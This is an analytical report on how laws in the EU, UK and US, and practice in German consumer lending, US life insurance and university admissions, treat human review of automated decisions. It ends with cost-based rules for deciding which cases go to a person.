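The Amsterdam Court of Appeal considered what counts as real human involvement in April 2023, in one of several rulings on ride-hailing drivers. Uber had closed drivers' accounts after its software flagged signs of fraud. It argued that members of its risk team had investigated the signals and that two of them had to agree before it closed an account. A lower court had accepted this argument in 2021.

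The appeal court concluded that the involvement of Uber's employees was little more than symbolic, and that the decisions were solely automated. Uber had not made clear what qualifications and knowledge the employees had, and the employees had not spoken with the drivers to hear their side before deciding.

A second signature did not help Uber, because the court wanted evidence of what the people who signed had contributed. A bank in Uber's position would have to show what training its officers have, what they looked at, and whether they could have reached a different result. It might also have to explain why nobody called the translator about her four months of low income, since a two-minute call would have revealed the parental leave. The ruling doesn't bind courts in other countries, and closing an account for alleged fraud carries a more serious accusation than refusing a loan. Still,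 it shows that a court may refuse to accept an institution's description of its own process without evidence.

In 2025, the Dutch data protection authority put out for consultation practical guidance on similar concerns. The guidance covers the reviewer's knowledge and authority, the design of the system, the process around the decision and the organisation's governance. It includes working conditions, such as whether the reviewer has enough time and whether the screen steers him towards agreement. A bank could fail on these points even if its officers are experienced and have full authority to override the model.

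Article 22 may change. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed amending it as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package that *Explaining Digital Omnibus* (Rijo, 2026) describes as a way to cut business compliance costs. The amendment would clarify that automation can be "necessary" for a contract even if a person could have made the same decision. A bank could then automate its refusals with less legal risk, and would have less reason to employ someone just to sign them.

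None of this is law yet. The member states agreed their negotiating position on 21 October 2026, according to the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). A week later, The Paypers' *EU Council backs GDPR change on AI data use* (2026) reported that the European Parliament had yet to adopt its own. After it does, the institutions must negotiate a common text, and the existing wording applies until they agree on one.

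### Meaningful involvement in the UK and California

The UK has replaced its version of Article 22. Under the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, whose rules on automated decisions took effect in February 2026, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone applying this test must consider, among other things, how far the decision relies on profiling. The government can also make regulations about what counts as meaningful.

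The Act also relaxed the restrictions on automated decisions. A UK institution may now automate most significant decisions without meeting one of the three exceptions, as long as it informs the person, lets her make representations, and lets her obtain human intervention and contest the result. The old restrictions still apply mainly to sensitive data such as health records. An ordinary lender in London therefore gains less by adding a nominal reviewer than a lender in Frankfurt does, because it avoids some safeguards but could have automated the decision anyway. A UK life insurer that uses medical data gains more than the London lender because it still faces the old restrictions.

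The UK regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), consulted on draft guidance on the new rules in 2026. Under its existing AI guidance, reviewers should already weigh the system's recommendation and consider all the input data as well as additional factors. They must have the authority and competence to go against the recommendation. If reviewers routinely agree with the system and can't show that they genuinely assessed its output, the ICO may class their decisions as solely automated. An institution with a high rate of agreement therefore needs other evidence of genuine review, though the rate itself is not an offence.

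California has written its test into the definition of the technology. Its privacy regulations cover automated tools that replace or substantially replace human decision-making, and a business avoids that label only if a person does three things:

- knows how to interpret and use the output to make the decision
- reviews and analyses the output and any other information relevant to the decision
- has the authority to make or change the decision on the basis of that analysis

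If a business meets all of these conditions, the duties on automated decisions do not apply, including the notice before use, the right to opt out and the right to information about how the tool worked. Businesses that already use such tools for significant decisions have until 1 January 2027 to comply.

This is one of the clearest definitions of human involvement in any law, but it covers few of the decisions discussed here. The regulations apply to lending and enrolment in education, but the final version dropped insurance. California's privacy statute also exempts personal information covered by the federal financial-privacy law, and that includes much of what a bank holds about a loan applicant. The statute applies only to businesses, so it excludes public universities and most non-profit ones.

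### The EU's AI Act

A bank can't avoid the AI Act by adding a loan officer to the decision, because the Act classifies systems by their intended use. Annex III, the Act's list of high-risk uses, covers only some of the standard examples of co-decision.

| Field | On the high-risk list | Not on the list |
|---|---|---|
| Credit | Assessing the creditworthiness of individuals or setting their credit score | Loans to companies; detecting financial fraud |
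| Insurance | Risk assessment and pricing for individuals in life and health insurance | Motor, home and travel insurance; handling of claims |
| Education | Deciding access or admission, or assigning people to institutions, at all levels | Purely administrative tools, such as timetabling |

The translator is protected even though she is self-employed, because the bank is assessing her as an individual. If she set up a company and the company applied, the bank's model would probably fall outside the list.

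The Act makes an exception for listed systems that don't materially influence the outcome, for instance because they only perform a preparatory task. But a system that profiles individuals is always high-risk, and predicting whether a particular person will repay a loan is profiling. A bank therefore can't use the exception by describing its model's proposals as preparation for the officer's decision.

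Article 14 places duties mainly on the provider, the company that develops the system. The provider must design the system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. Those people must be able to understand the system's capacities and limits, notice malfunctions, interpret its output correctly, and disregard or reverse that output. They should also be able to stay aware of automation bias, but the Act does not require the provider to prove that they resist it.

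Article 26 covers the deployer, the institution that uses the system. It must assign oversight to people who have the necessary competence, training, authority and support. It must also follow the provider's instructions, monitor the system, keep the logs under its control for at least six months, and tell applicants that it is using a high-risk system in decisions about them. Before first use, lenders and life and health insurers must assess the system's effects on fundamental rights, including how human oversight will work.

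None of these duties applies yet. They were due to start in August 2026, but the EU adopted the AI part of the Omnibus on 29 June, as Society for Computers & Law's *EU Council backs simpler data protection, cookie and cyber reporting rules* notes. The new start date for stand-alone high-risk systems, which would include a credit-scoring model, is 2 December 2027, according to a paper attached to *Response to Consultation*, a submission by the AI-governance company GOLDAi. A model already on the market by then comes under the high-risk rules only once its design changes significantly, so some banks may have a reason to leave an old model unchanged.

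### Presence and effectiveness

Baum and Laux argue that the two EU laws regulate different things. As worded, Article 22 concerns whether a person was present in the decision process, so a loan officer who confirms everything might satisfy it. Article 14 concerns whether oversight is effective. Baum and Laux define a human overseer as someone systematically prepared to monitor the system and in a position to intervene, so as to substantially reduce its risks. Having to sign each decision doesn't make the officer an overseer in this sense. A well-prepared supervisor with a veto might protect applicants better than an officer who signs every file.

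I would expect the difference to be smaller in court than on paper.

Under the 2018 guidelines and the Uber ruling, a signature alone already doesn't count as human involvement for the purposes of Article 22. Article 14 mostly obliges a provider to build a system that people can oversee, which doesn't guarantee the translator that anyone examined her file.

The two laws can treat the same review process differently. Suppose a bank sends refusals after 24 hours unless a trained supervisor stops them, and she opens the one in ten that look most doubtful. This could be good oversight under Article 14 of the AI Act, but the nine in ten she never opened would probably be solely automated decisions under Article 22 of the GDPR, so the bank would need an exception for them.

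If the bank has its officer sign every file instead, he becomes part of the process he is supposed to watch. Baum and Laux think this can weaken the critical distance that oversight needs, but they accept that a separate overseer is sometimes impractical. They suggest having an independent person review overall patterns, and designing the system to show where the officer's judgement departs from an independent benchmark.

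### Colorado and the insurance regulators

Colorado's 2024 AI Act covered any system that was a "substantial factor" in a consequential decision, including decisions on loans, insurance and enrolment, so it would normally cover a co-decision. Applicants could appeal an adverse decision, with human review where technically feasible. Legislators postponed the start from February to June 2026, then appear to have replaced the act in May 2026 with a narrower law that starts in January 2027. The replacement seems to keep a form of human review after an adverse decision, but the plans have changed often, so anyone relying on it should check the current text.

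US insurance regulators mostly focus on insurers' controls and on discrimination. In 2023 the National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC), through which state regulators coordinate, adopted a model bulletin that roughly half the states have since issued in some form. Under the bulletin, regulators expect insurers to have a written programme for governing AI, with controls in proportion to the risk to consumers. One factor in judging that risk is how far people are involved in the final decision, so an insurer can justify lighter controls by pointing to its underwriters, although it still needs a programme. The bulletin doesn't set a detailed test of whether those underwriters contribute to the decision.

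Colorado has a separate regulation for insurers that use external consumer data, such as credit information or purchasing habits, and models built on that data. It has covered life insurance since 2023 and private car and health insurance since 2025. An insurer must have a governance and risk management framework designed to detect and prevent unfair discrimination based on race, even if an underwriter confirms each proposal.

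New York's financial regulator took a similar approach in a 2024 circular letter on insurance underwriting and pricing. The letter covers systems that supplement traditional underwriting as well as those that replace it, and the regulator expects insurers to test them for unfair discrimination. Such testing has an advantage over any test of human involvement, because even a careful underwriter who sees one file at a time is unlikely to notice that a model underrates a whole group.

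### A committee that must judge merit

In France, a university admissions decision is lawful only if humans are involved in making it. School-leavers apply through a national platform, Parcoursup, and the universities' examining committees may use their own algorithms to help sort the applications. A students' union challenged the limits on access to information about those algorithms.

The Constitutional Council ruled on the challenge in April 2020, in decision 2020-834 QPC. It noted that a decision on an application cannot be based only on an algorithm, because the committee, and then the head of the institution, must assess the applicant's merits. It accepted limits on disclosure to protect the secrecy of the committees' deliberations. But it held that, after the admissions round, each institution must publish its criteria and state to what extent it used an algorithm to examine the applications.

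The ruling does not specify how much assessment is enough. Suppose a committee receives 5,000 applications for 1,000 places, lets a formula rank them by weighted grades, and reads the 300 files nearest the cut-off. It has plainly used its judgement on those 300. It is much less clear that it has assessed the merits of the applicant in 4,200th place, since in that case it only chose the weights. Publication would at least reveal that a formula did most of the sorting, but only after the places had been filled.

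### Ability, authority and incentive

Financial regulators have come closest to describing a reviewer's everyday work. The Financial Stability Board (FSB) coordinates the work of national financial authorities and makes non-binding recommendations. The consultation draft of its *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, published in June 2026, describes human oversight as meaningful if people have "sufficient ability, authority, and incentive to intervene".

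Most of the legal tests leave out incentives, but incentives may decide what happens to the translator's file. Suppose a proper examination takes 20 minutes and a confirmation takes two. An officer whose bonus depends on the number of files he closes has a strong reason to confirm, even if he is well trained and free to override. The draft recommends performance measures that reward the quality of oversight decisions. It also recommends tracking overrides of the AI, looking for patterns in them, and checking whether the overseers are effective. For AI agents, it would have firms investigate people who consistently approve recommendations without changes, and people whose overrides suggest the system is badly misaligned with what the firm wants.

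The draft suggests that a person approve each output only where accuracy matters more than speed, and gives the approval of a health insurance claim as an example. Its example for loan refusals is an appeal by a customer who suspects bias, so a person becomes involved only after the refusal.

The FSB published the final version on 15 October. It now describes more intensive human oversight as critical in higher-risk uses and recommends clear triggers for when an AI agent must seek human approval, according to CNA's *Global financial watchdog calls for more human oversight of agentic AI*. The Greek trade press report *Ανθρώπινη έγκριση βάσει κινδύνου προτείνει το FSB για τους AI agents* (InfoCom, 2026) says oversight still depends on the materiality, risk, autonomy, complexity and explainability of each use.

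### Where a signature changes the duties

The tests agree about authority and differ most about time and proof.

| Test | Authority | Competence | Information | Time | Proof |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR Article 22, under the 2018 guidelines | Can change the decision | Required | All relevant data | Not specified | Role recorded in the impact assessment |
| Dutch guidance | Can depart from the output | Required | Enough to judge the case | Enough for a real assessment | Monitoring by the organisation |
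| UK Act and ICO guidance | Can go against the recommendation | Required | All input data and additional factors | Not specified in the Act | Evidence of genuine assessment |
| California | Can make or change the decision | Can interpret and use the output | Output and other relevant information | Not specified | No set record of each review |
| AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 | Can disregard or reverse the output | Competence and training | Enough to interpret the output and know its limits | Only "necessary support" | System logs, kept for at least six months |
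| FSB draft | Required | "Ability" | Enough to assess the output | Not specified; rewards for thoroughness | Analysis of overrides; checks on overseers |

Nobody sets a minimum time per file. An officer who handles 60 files in an eight-hour day has eight minutes for each, which may be enough to read a payslip but not to find out whether the translator settled a debt two years ago. A regulator could hardly set one minimum for every kind of case, but it could ask a bank how long its officers take and what they can check in that time.

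Real human involvement is difficult to prove because an institution's ordinary records rarely distinguish validation from rubber-stamping. According to GOLDAi's submission, for a human decision to count as independent, the reviewer must have delegated authority, receive the relevant evidence, follow an applicable process and leave a record that others can review. The company has a commercial interest in such records, since its prototype implements parts of the system it recommends, but a bank would need much the same things to answer the Amsterdam court's questions.

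Under the GDPR's Article 22, the UK Act and California's regulations, institutions can avoid duties by adding a person to the decision. The safeguards against abuse vary. In the EU, authorities and courts can disregard a token reviewer, and under the SCHUFA judgment the agency's score can itself count as a decision before any reviewer sees it. In the UK, the ICO demands evidence, and the government can tighten the definition of human involvement. California relies on its three conditions. Under the NAIC bulletin, involving a person can reduce the controls expected of an insurer, and little stops the insurer from overstating what its underwriters do. Institutions can't avoid duties this way under the AI Act, the Colorado and New York insurance rules, or the Consumer Credit Directive's right to a human review, which also covers partly automated assessments.

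A stricter test of human involvement could lead to less of it. Suppose a bank refers 12,000 files a year to officers and a real examination takes 20 minutes. Examining them all would take 4,000 hours, the work of about two and a half full-time officers. If the bank instead automates those decisions under the contract exception and reviews only the files of the 3% of applicants who ask, it needs 120 hours. Automation therefore becomes more attractive as courts insist on real work before a refusal, and the Commission's proposed change to Article 22 would also make it legally safer.

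## How do lenders, insurers and universities divide the work today?

An institution can involve a person before the model runs, after it runs, or only when the model gives no clear answer. Consumer lenders in Germany do all three, sometimes within one application. US life insurers use their models mainly to decide how much medical evidence to collect. At Virginia Tech, a large public university, a model and a human reader both score application essays.

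### A consumer loan in Germany

Züger and colleagues reconstructed how German banks decide on consumer loans. They held a roundtable with 13 experts and then interviewed 19 people in 13 sessions. Ten interviewees worked for lenders, in jobs ranging from management to auditing and IT. The others included staff of the financial regulator BaFin, SCHUFA and debt counselling services. The study covers loans of up to about €1 million. Banks involve even more people in decisions on larger loans.

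If the freelance translator applies at a branch, a front-desk adviser helps her enter her finances in the bank's form. The bank's system combines these details with her account history and an outside credit score, usually SCHUFA's, and shows the adviser a coloured light. Green means he should generally approve the loan, and red means he should reject it. Yellow means the system has no clear recommendation, so he passes the application to a risk analyst.

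This is a referral, though Züger and colleagues call it an escalation. The analyst can consider criteria that the system ignores and decide largely independently of it. According to one credit-risk manager in the study, an analyst may approve a loan despite a poor rating or refuse one despite a good rating. A bank should set the width of the yellow band according to the cost of mistakes and of the analysts' time.

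Interviewees said that these systems use fixed rules, not machine learning. The bank's managers choose the rules and its IT staff program them. A rule might give an applicant a yellow light if her instalments would exceed 40% of her income. Yet staff who worked closely with the systems called them AI, and some experts in the lending business greatly overestimated what the systems could do. An adviser may be more reluctant to overrule a red light if he believes it reflects patterns in a million past loans than if he knows that somebody at head office picked the limit.

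The form has no box for parental leave, so some advisers bypass the system and process the application manually. One banker recalled a home loan for parents on leave that he had never expected his bank to grant, until an employee told him to do everything manually. Another adviser had a client who took severance pay from his employer ten months before his pension was due to start. The money easily covered the gap, but the form showed no income, so the system would always have proposed a refusal.

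The system shows a yellow light and refers an application when its result is unclear, but a man with no income looks like a clear refusal, so such cases aren't referred. Somebody has to notice that the form leaves out the decisive fact, and an adviser at a branch can because he is talking to the client. An online applicant enters the same figures, has no free-text field for adding that fact, and may get a red light that nobody questions. Züger and colleagues warn that further automation could leave applicants as the only people who interact with the system, although they know little about its criteria.

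The same discretion can also hurt an applicant. One adviser described colleagues who turned down a sound business customer because the bank had once suffered a default in that industry. A financial researcher had heard a lender's representative say that his institution would reject even a consumer loan that looked fine on paper if an employee had a bad gut feeling about it.

The interviews show which routes exist, but not how many applications go through each one or whether the analysts' decisions turn out better than the system's would have. Much of the praise for human experience in the study also comes from people who are paid for that experience.

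### A life policy without a blood test

In a traditional application for US life insurance, the applicant has a medical exam, gives blood and urine samples, and waits for an underwriter to read the results. Accelerated underwriting lets some applicants skip the tests. For the *2022 Accelerated Underwriting Practices Survey Report*, Klein and Li (2023) asked 24 US life insurers how they do this.

If the forty-year-old man with one high blood pressure reading on his record applies for $200,000 of cover in the US, he first has to fall within the insurer's limits, most commonly ages 18 to 60 and cover of $100,000 to $1 million. On average, 59% of applications were eligible in 2022. An algorithm then evaluates his answers together with other records. Most insurers used prescription histories, driving records and data from MIB, an exchange where insurers share information from earlier applications.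 Eleven of the 24 insurers also used credit data.

The algorithm determines whether he can skip the tests. At about half of the insurers, the same algorithm also assigns his risk class, which sets the price. Klein and Li published the average shares of eligible applications that took each route in 2021, and what became of them:

| Route | All eligible applications | Policy issued | Withdrawn or not taken up | Declined or postponed |
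|---|---|---|---|---|
| No tests, no underwriter | 18% | 14% | 2% | 2% |
| Underwriter, no tests | 37% | 28% | 7% | 2% |
| Underwriter and tests | 44% | 32% | 8% | 4% |

An underwriter therefore worked on roughly four in five eligible applications. The figures weight every insurer equally, whatever its size, so the table describes the average insurer better than the average applicant. Only 17 to 19 insurers answered. Some had an underwriter review every application, while one issued policies on 64% of its eligible applications without tests or an underwriter.

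This arrangement is better for the man with the blood pressure reading than the German traffic light. If the reading stops the algorithm from clearing him, his application usually gets a closer look, and an underwriter can order the tests. Thirteen of the 24 insurers also had a hybrid route, in which a doctor's statement or health record can make the blood test unnecessary. The model's mistake would probably mean a blood test and a delay of a few weeks, but he would not lose the policy.

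The exception is the 2% of eligible applications that insurers declined or postponed without tests or review by an underwriter. At one insurer the share was 19%. Some of these applicants may have reported an illness that would have disqualified them however their file was interpreted. But if the algorithm misinterpreted a record, there was no underwriter to catch the error.

More recent figures suggest that eligibility has levelled off. Gen Re's *Individual Life Underwriting Continues to Evolve in 2025* (2025), a reinsurer's survey of 30 US life insurers, also found that an average of 59% of applications qualify for an accelerated route, though it may define eligibility differently. Claims about full automation are harder to compare because the industry has no standard definition of "straight-through processing", according to the Society of Actuaries' *A Decade into Accelerated Underwriting*.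 Some insurers use the term only for decisions without an underwriter, while others offer several accelerated routes with varying amounts of human work.

### How insurers check the algorithm

A bank finds out within a few years whether its borrowers repay, but a life insurer would have to wait much longer for death claims to show that its algorithm was too lenient. The reinsurer Munich Re's guide *Accelerated Underwriting* describes two common ways to find mistakes sooner. In a random holdout, the insurer gives medical tests to a random sample of the applicants whom the algorithm would have excused from them. In a post-issue audit, it obtains a doctor's statement or health record after the policy has started.

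Suppose the algorithm clears 1,000 applicants, the insurer holds out 40 of them at random for testing, and the tests reveal two smokers who had said they didn't smoke. That is 5%, which suggests about 48 more among the 960 it didn't test. Because this estimate is based on only two cases, the true number could be anywhere from a handful to well over a hundred, so a small insurer needs years of holdouts to get a useful estimate.

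The estimate works only because the insurer picked the 40 at random rather than choosing ones that looked suspicious. The Society of Actuaries' *Accelerated Underwriting* makes this point about targeted audits and relies on random ones, using data that Munich Re collected over 11 years on more than 33,000 people in 30 programmes.

In Klein and Li's survey, insurers held out an average of 4% of cases in 2022, down from 8% in 2019, mainly because one company cut its share sharply. Sixty-three per cent of insurers audited policies after issuing them, and the average share of policies audited was 6%. In a 2024 survey by Gen Re, 63% of companies used random holdouts.

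Insurers express the result as mortality slippage, which is the extra mortality they expect because the accelerated route puts some people in too favourable a class. If full underwriting would lead to 100 deaths over some period, a slippage of 9% means 109 deaths. Klein and Li's respondents estimated an average slippage of 17% from holdouts and 9% from audits. Individual insurers' holdout estimates ranged from −4% to 70%, a spread that reflects small samples as much as the algorithms. More recently, about 66% of insurers in a Gen Re survey put their slippage between 6% and 15%, according to Insurance Business' *Life insurers widen accelerated underwriting*. Waiving the tests evidently misclassifies some people, which insurers accept in return for faster decisions.

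The insurers audited policies mainly to find misrepresentation and fraud, and all of them said they would rescind an accelerated policy over a material misrepresentation.

Holdouts test people whom the algorithm would have accepted, and audits examine people who already have a policy, so neither check covers applicants whom the insurer declined outright without an underwriter. Most applicants whom the algorithm doesn't clear still go to an underwriter, who can discover that there was nothing wrong with them. But if the algorithm wrongly declines outright everyone who takes a certain harmless drug, the insurer could run both checks for years without finding out.

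### An essay at Virginia Tech

Virginia Tech received a record 57,622 first-year applications for about 7,000 places in autumn 2025, and each applicant wrote four short essays. Through that admissions cycle, two people scored each essay on a 12-point scale, and a third read it if their scores differed by more than four points. Since the following cycle, according to the university's announcement, one person and one language model have scored each essay, and a second person reads it if the two scores differ by more than two points.

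A team led by Louis Hickman, a psychologist at Virginia Tech, developed the model, according to the university's *FAQs*. *After mass AI college-cheating freakout, many admissions offices are using it* (Gecker, 2025) reports that the university spent three years on the model and trained it on past essays and the scoring rubric.

The model scores essays but doesn't propose whom to admit. Admissions staff decide that using the whole application, so humans and the model share the essay scoring but not the admission decision. Still, a few points on four essays might matter for an applicant close to the cut-off.

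The new threshold is stricter for any given pair of scores. If a reader gives an essay 9 points and the model gives it 6, a second person reads it, whereas the same scores from two human readers would not have triggered another reading. But the threshold's usefulness depends on the model. A model that gave every essay a 7 would be worthless, yet it would confirm every human score from 5 to 9. A model trained on past scores may also reproduce the tastes of the people who gave them, in which case its score will be close to that of a reader who undervalues an unusual essay.

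Virginia Tech has apparently not published how often the second person stepped in or whose score they then supported, which would help in judging the system. Juan Espinoza, its vice provost in charge of enrolment, put the time saved at 8,000 hours or more. A human reader takes about two minutes per essay, so reading all 230,000 essays once takes about 7,700 hours. The estimate therefore seems to count the reader whom the model replaced, without subtracting the extra readings that disagreements cause.

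Later reports have added little about accuracy. In January 2026, partway through the first cycle, Dnes.bg's *AI чете есета, подпомага за подбора на студенти в САЩ* repeated the 8,000-hour figure and the university's plan to announce decisions about a month early. In November, during the next cycle, CNN's *As students rely on AI in college applications, admissions offices scramble* (2026) listed Virginia Tech among the universities testing AI to keep up with the volume of applications. There is fair evidence that the system saves time, but no evidence about its accuracy comparable to an insurer's random holdouts.

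The university's announcements also don't specify whether the human reader can see the model's score before giving his own. He probably scores first, since they describe the model as confirming his score. If he sees the model's 6 first, he may well give an 8 instead of a 9, and then nobody else reads the essay.

### Other ways to read an application

The University of North Carolina at Chapel Hill reversed its decision to rate the writing quality of essays automatically, according to CNN. A spokesperson said the ratings had become less useful because of applicants' widespread use of AI writing tools. Virginia Tech could face the same problem. Even if a model scores essays exactly as it did in testing, its scores may become less informative each year as more applicants submit competent prose that they didn't write.

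The California Institute of Technology (Caltech) uses AI to gather evidence. Applicants who submit a research project answer an AI voice's questions about it on video. Faculty and admissions officers review the recording, so they can watch the original answers instead of relying on a number. The Los Angeles Times' *AI is scoring college essays and conducting interviews* (2026) reports that the tool helped screen about 10% of recent early applicants. According to the same article, the University of California campuses and the University of Southern California use only human readers.

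Human reading is fairly inexpensive. The University of Michigan received over 115,000 undergraduate applications for autumn 2026 and spends $500,000 a year on 125 to 150 part-time readers who help with the essays, according to Higher Ed Dive's *3 admissions experts on why they require — or nixed — supplemental essays*. That is a little over $4 per application. A large university has stronger reasons than cost to use a model, since it would not have to recruit and train so many readers every autumn and could tell applicants the result sooner.

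### When a language model prepares the file

In some newer designs, a conventional scoring system proposes a decision and a language model writes the reasons for it. *An approach to integrate generative artificial intelligence into automated credit decision-making processes*, by Quirini, Guerra and Mariani, describes one such design for household credit. Quirini works for the Italian bank Monte dei Paschi di Siena, and the other two work for Experian, a credit data company.

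In one paper's design, the scoring system produces a green, yellow or red light based on the applicant's risk and ability to pay and the bank's expected profit. A language model then retrieves the relevant laws and bank policies, checks whether the proposed outcome complies with them, and drafts an explanation for the credit analyst. In the paper's example, the instalments would take up 33% of the applicant's income and the bank would expect to lose €640, so the request fails the thresholds in one section of the bank's policy. If the language model can't find a suitable document, it should abstain and flag the case for human review.

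Quirini and colleagues call this a "four-eyes" model supported by AI, but the second check is weaker than in a German bank. A German risk analyst can bring in facts that the form left out, while the language model has only the rulebook and the figures the scoring system used. In the translator's case, it would correctly explain that her recent income was too low and cite the right section, but it would not mention her parental leave, which appears nowhere in its material. A polished explanation could make it harder for the analyst to notice that something is missing. Quirini and colleagues describe the architecture but report no test of whether analysts decide better with it.

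*CredWise* (Tiwari, 2026) describes a more cautious research prototype that leaves the decision to a human reviewer. The prototype shows the reviewer an estimated chance of default, the factors that raised or lowered it, relevant passages from a lending policy, and portfolio statistics. It keeps these separate so that the reviewer can trace each one to its source.

The prototype also leaves that reviewer much to do. Tiwari trained the model on US loans from 2007 to 2016 and tested it on 56,311 loans from 2018, with a cut-off at a 23% risk of default. The accuracy and related scores in the paper imply that the model flagged about 39 of every 100 loans, and that about 10 of those 39 borrowers defaulted. The other 29 repaid, as expected with such a cut-off, and the reviewer can't tell even from a tidy file which of the 39 to refuse. Tiwari tested the combined file on a single applicant and checked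 that all the parts were present and valid, which shows that the software works but not that it improves anyone's judgement.

Language models now assemble files in admissions too. In November 2026 Syracuse University announced that AI would do the first review of applicants' transcripts, as Higher Ed Dive's *Syracuse University adds AI review to undergraduate admissions* reports. The software puts grades on a uniform scale, gathers information about the applicant's school and drafts a short summary. Admissions readers can also ask it questions about the application. Staff still review every application and make every decision.

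Software summaries can hide mistakes, but they can also help readers avoid them. If the software misconverts the grades on a foreign transcript, the summary shows a wrong average, and the reader will find the mistake only if he opens the transcript and knows the foreign grading scale. But summaries could also draw attention to details that a tired reader could easily overlook, such as an illness or a death in the family. Stony Brook University in New York is testing such summaries of essays and recommendation letters, according to Gecker. A bank could use a similar tool to spot the translator's parental leave if it first gave her a place to mention it.

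Preparing a file is hard to separate from judging it. The University of Pennsylvania describes its use of AI in admissions as "administrative rather than evaluative", and includes interpreting grading scales consistently among the administrative tasks. That description is fair for most applicants, but when an applicant has a foreign transcript, converting her grades may be the most important judgement anyone makes about her.

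### Which cases does nobody examine?

British financial firms report that few of their uses of AI run entirely without people. Sisodia cites a 2024 survey by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority in which 75% of responding firms used AI. Of the uses they reported, 55% involved some automated decision-making, but only 2% were fully autonomous. He sees this as consistent with the view that firms automate parts of the work faster than they hand over final responsibility.

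The 2% is a share of AI uses, not of decisions. If a bank has 50 uses of AI and one is fully autonomous, its autonomous share is 2%, even if that one system decides nine in ten of its credit card applications. The survey also covers all kinds of work in finance, including fraud detection and cybersecurity. A lender that automatically refuses applicants under fixed rules, like those in the German study, might not report this as AI.

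The sectors differ in whom they assign to each case and in which mistakes get past them:

| | German consumer loans | US accelerated life insurance | Virginia Tech essays |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the system produces | A green, yellow or red light | A decision on medical tests, often with a risk class | A score on a 12-point scale |
| Who handles a routine case | A front-desk adviser, at a branch | An underwriter, or nobody | One reader |
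| Who joins in a doubtful case | A risk analyst, on yellow | An underwriter, with or without tests | A second reader, if the scores differ by more than two points |
| What these people may change | The outcome; they can also bypass the system | The tests, and often the risk class and the offer | The essay score |
| Which mistake is likely to get through | A clear red light for someone whose situation doesn't fit the form | An automatic decline based on a misread record | A low score on which the reader and the model agree |

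The German banks bring in a second person when the system has no clear answer, and Virginia Tech does so when the reader and the model disagree. Both rules make sense, but neither helps an applicant when the decision looks clear to everyone and is wrong. Insurers use random holdouts to look for mistakes in cases that raised no doubts, but they test only the favourable decisions.

The other two could adopt the idea with little extra work. A bank could send a random one in 50 red-light applications to an analyst. Virginia Tech could have a second person read 2% of its essays even when the first reader and the model agree. That would be at most 4,600 essays and take about 150 of the 8,000 hours the university says the model saves.

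## Which cases should go to a person?

German banks use a yellow signal and Virginia Tech uses a two-point rule to bring in a second person when a case looks doubtful. How doubtful a case should look before that happens depends on how harmful mistakes are and how much the second person costs. Chow (1957) worked out this tradeoff for machines that read printed characters by assigning weights to errors, correct readings and cases where the machine gives no answer, then looking for the rule with the lowest expected loss.

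Engineers call the third possibility a reject option. If a smudged digit could be a 3 or an 8, the machine withholds its answer and a clerk reads the digit instead. ("Reject" here means withholding a prediction, not refusing an applicant.) *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) gives a version of Chow's rule that assigns a loss of 1 to a mistake and a loss of c to a withheld answer. The machine should withhold its answer whenever its most likely answer has a probability of at most 1 − c. If the loss from using a clerk is a fifth of the loss from a mistake, the machine should give the clerk every digit that it can't identify with more than 80% probability.

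### The referral band

A lender's two kinds of mistake have different costs, so it needs two thresholds. Let p be an applicant's chance of default, L the cost of a wrong approval and G the cost of a wrong refusal. R is the cost of a review, which includes the reviewer's labour and the mistakes he still makes. On average, approving the applicant costs pL, refusing her costs (1 − p)G, and referring her costs R. The bank should refer her if R is the smallest of the three, which means

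R/L < p < 1 − R/G.

Suppose a bank makes small loans. A default costs it €4,000, a good borrower brings in €800, and a review costs €240. The bank's referral band then runs from 6% (240/4,000) to 70% (1 − 240/800).

So far G includes only the bank's lost earnings. If a wrongly refused applicant also loses €1,200, for instance by borrowing from a more expensive lender, the full cost of a wrong refusal is €2,000. The lower limit stays at 6%, but the upper limit rises to 1 − 240/2,000, or 88%. The table shows the effect on four applicants.

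| Chance of default | Cost of approving | Cost of refusing, bank's loss only | Cost of refusing, applicant's loss included | Cost of review | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | €120 | €776 | €1,940 | €240 | Approve |
| 12% | €480 | €704 | €1,760 | €240 | Refer |
| 40% | €1,600 | €480 | €1,200 | €240 | Refer |
| 80% | €3,200 | €160 | €400 | €240 | Refuse, or refer if the applicant's loss counts |

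A bank that considers only its own money will automate some refusals that it would refer to a person if it also counted the applicant's money. The mathematics does not determine which G the bank should use.

Review is most valuable near the point where approving and refusing cost the same on average, which is a 16.7% chance of default if only the bank's loss counts. Either choice then costs €667 on average, so if a review costs more than that, no case is worth reviewing. *Fragility-aware Classification for Risk Characterization and Robust Learning* (2025) proves that a rule of this kind, which sends only the cases between two thresholds to review, minimises expected cost, but the proof assumes accurate probabilities and reviewers who make no mistakes.

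*Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) drops the second assumption. It considers software that reads figures from financial documents, and splits the cost of a review into labour and the errors that remain. The €240 might consist of €40 for the officer's time and the records he orders, plus €200 for a 5% chance that he still makes a €4,000 mistake. The split shows what a bank should improve. Here, halving the labour cost saves €20 per review, while halving the officer's errors saves €100.

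A 5% error rate is optimistic for an applicant whose risk really is 40%, since no officer can foresee who will lose a job next year. Reading the file is worthwhile only if it might change the estimate enough to change the decision. Suppose the officer finds a false entry in one in ten files at this level of risk, and the corrected estimate is 5%. Refusing such an applicant costs the bank €760 on average and approving her costs €200, so each discovery saves €560, or €56 per file read. This is slightly more than the €40 cost of the review. If he finds a false entry in only one file in 20, the saving drops to €28 and the review loses money, although 40% is well inside the band. If the applicant's loss is included, one discovery in 20 files saves €85 per file, which is again more than the review costs.

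The band is a useful first approximation, but it treats all applicants with the same score as equally worth reviewing. A bank also needs to know in which cases its officers are likely to find something the score missed.

### When the score is confidently wrong

The band also depends on the scores being calibrated, meaning that out of 1,000 applicants with an estimated risk of 12%, about 120 default. *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) points out that Chow's rule is optimal only if the probabilities are exact, which is impossible in practice. According to *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000), separate thresholds for different classes can do better when the probabilities contain errors.

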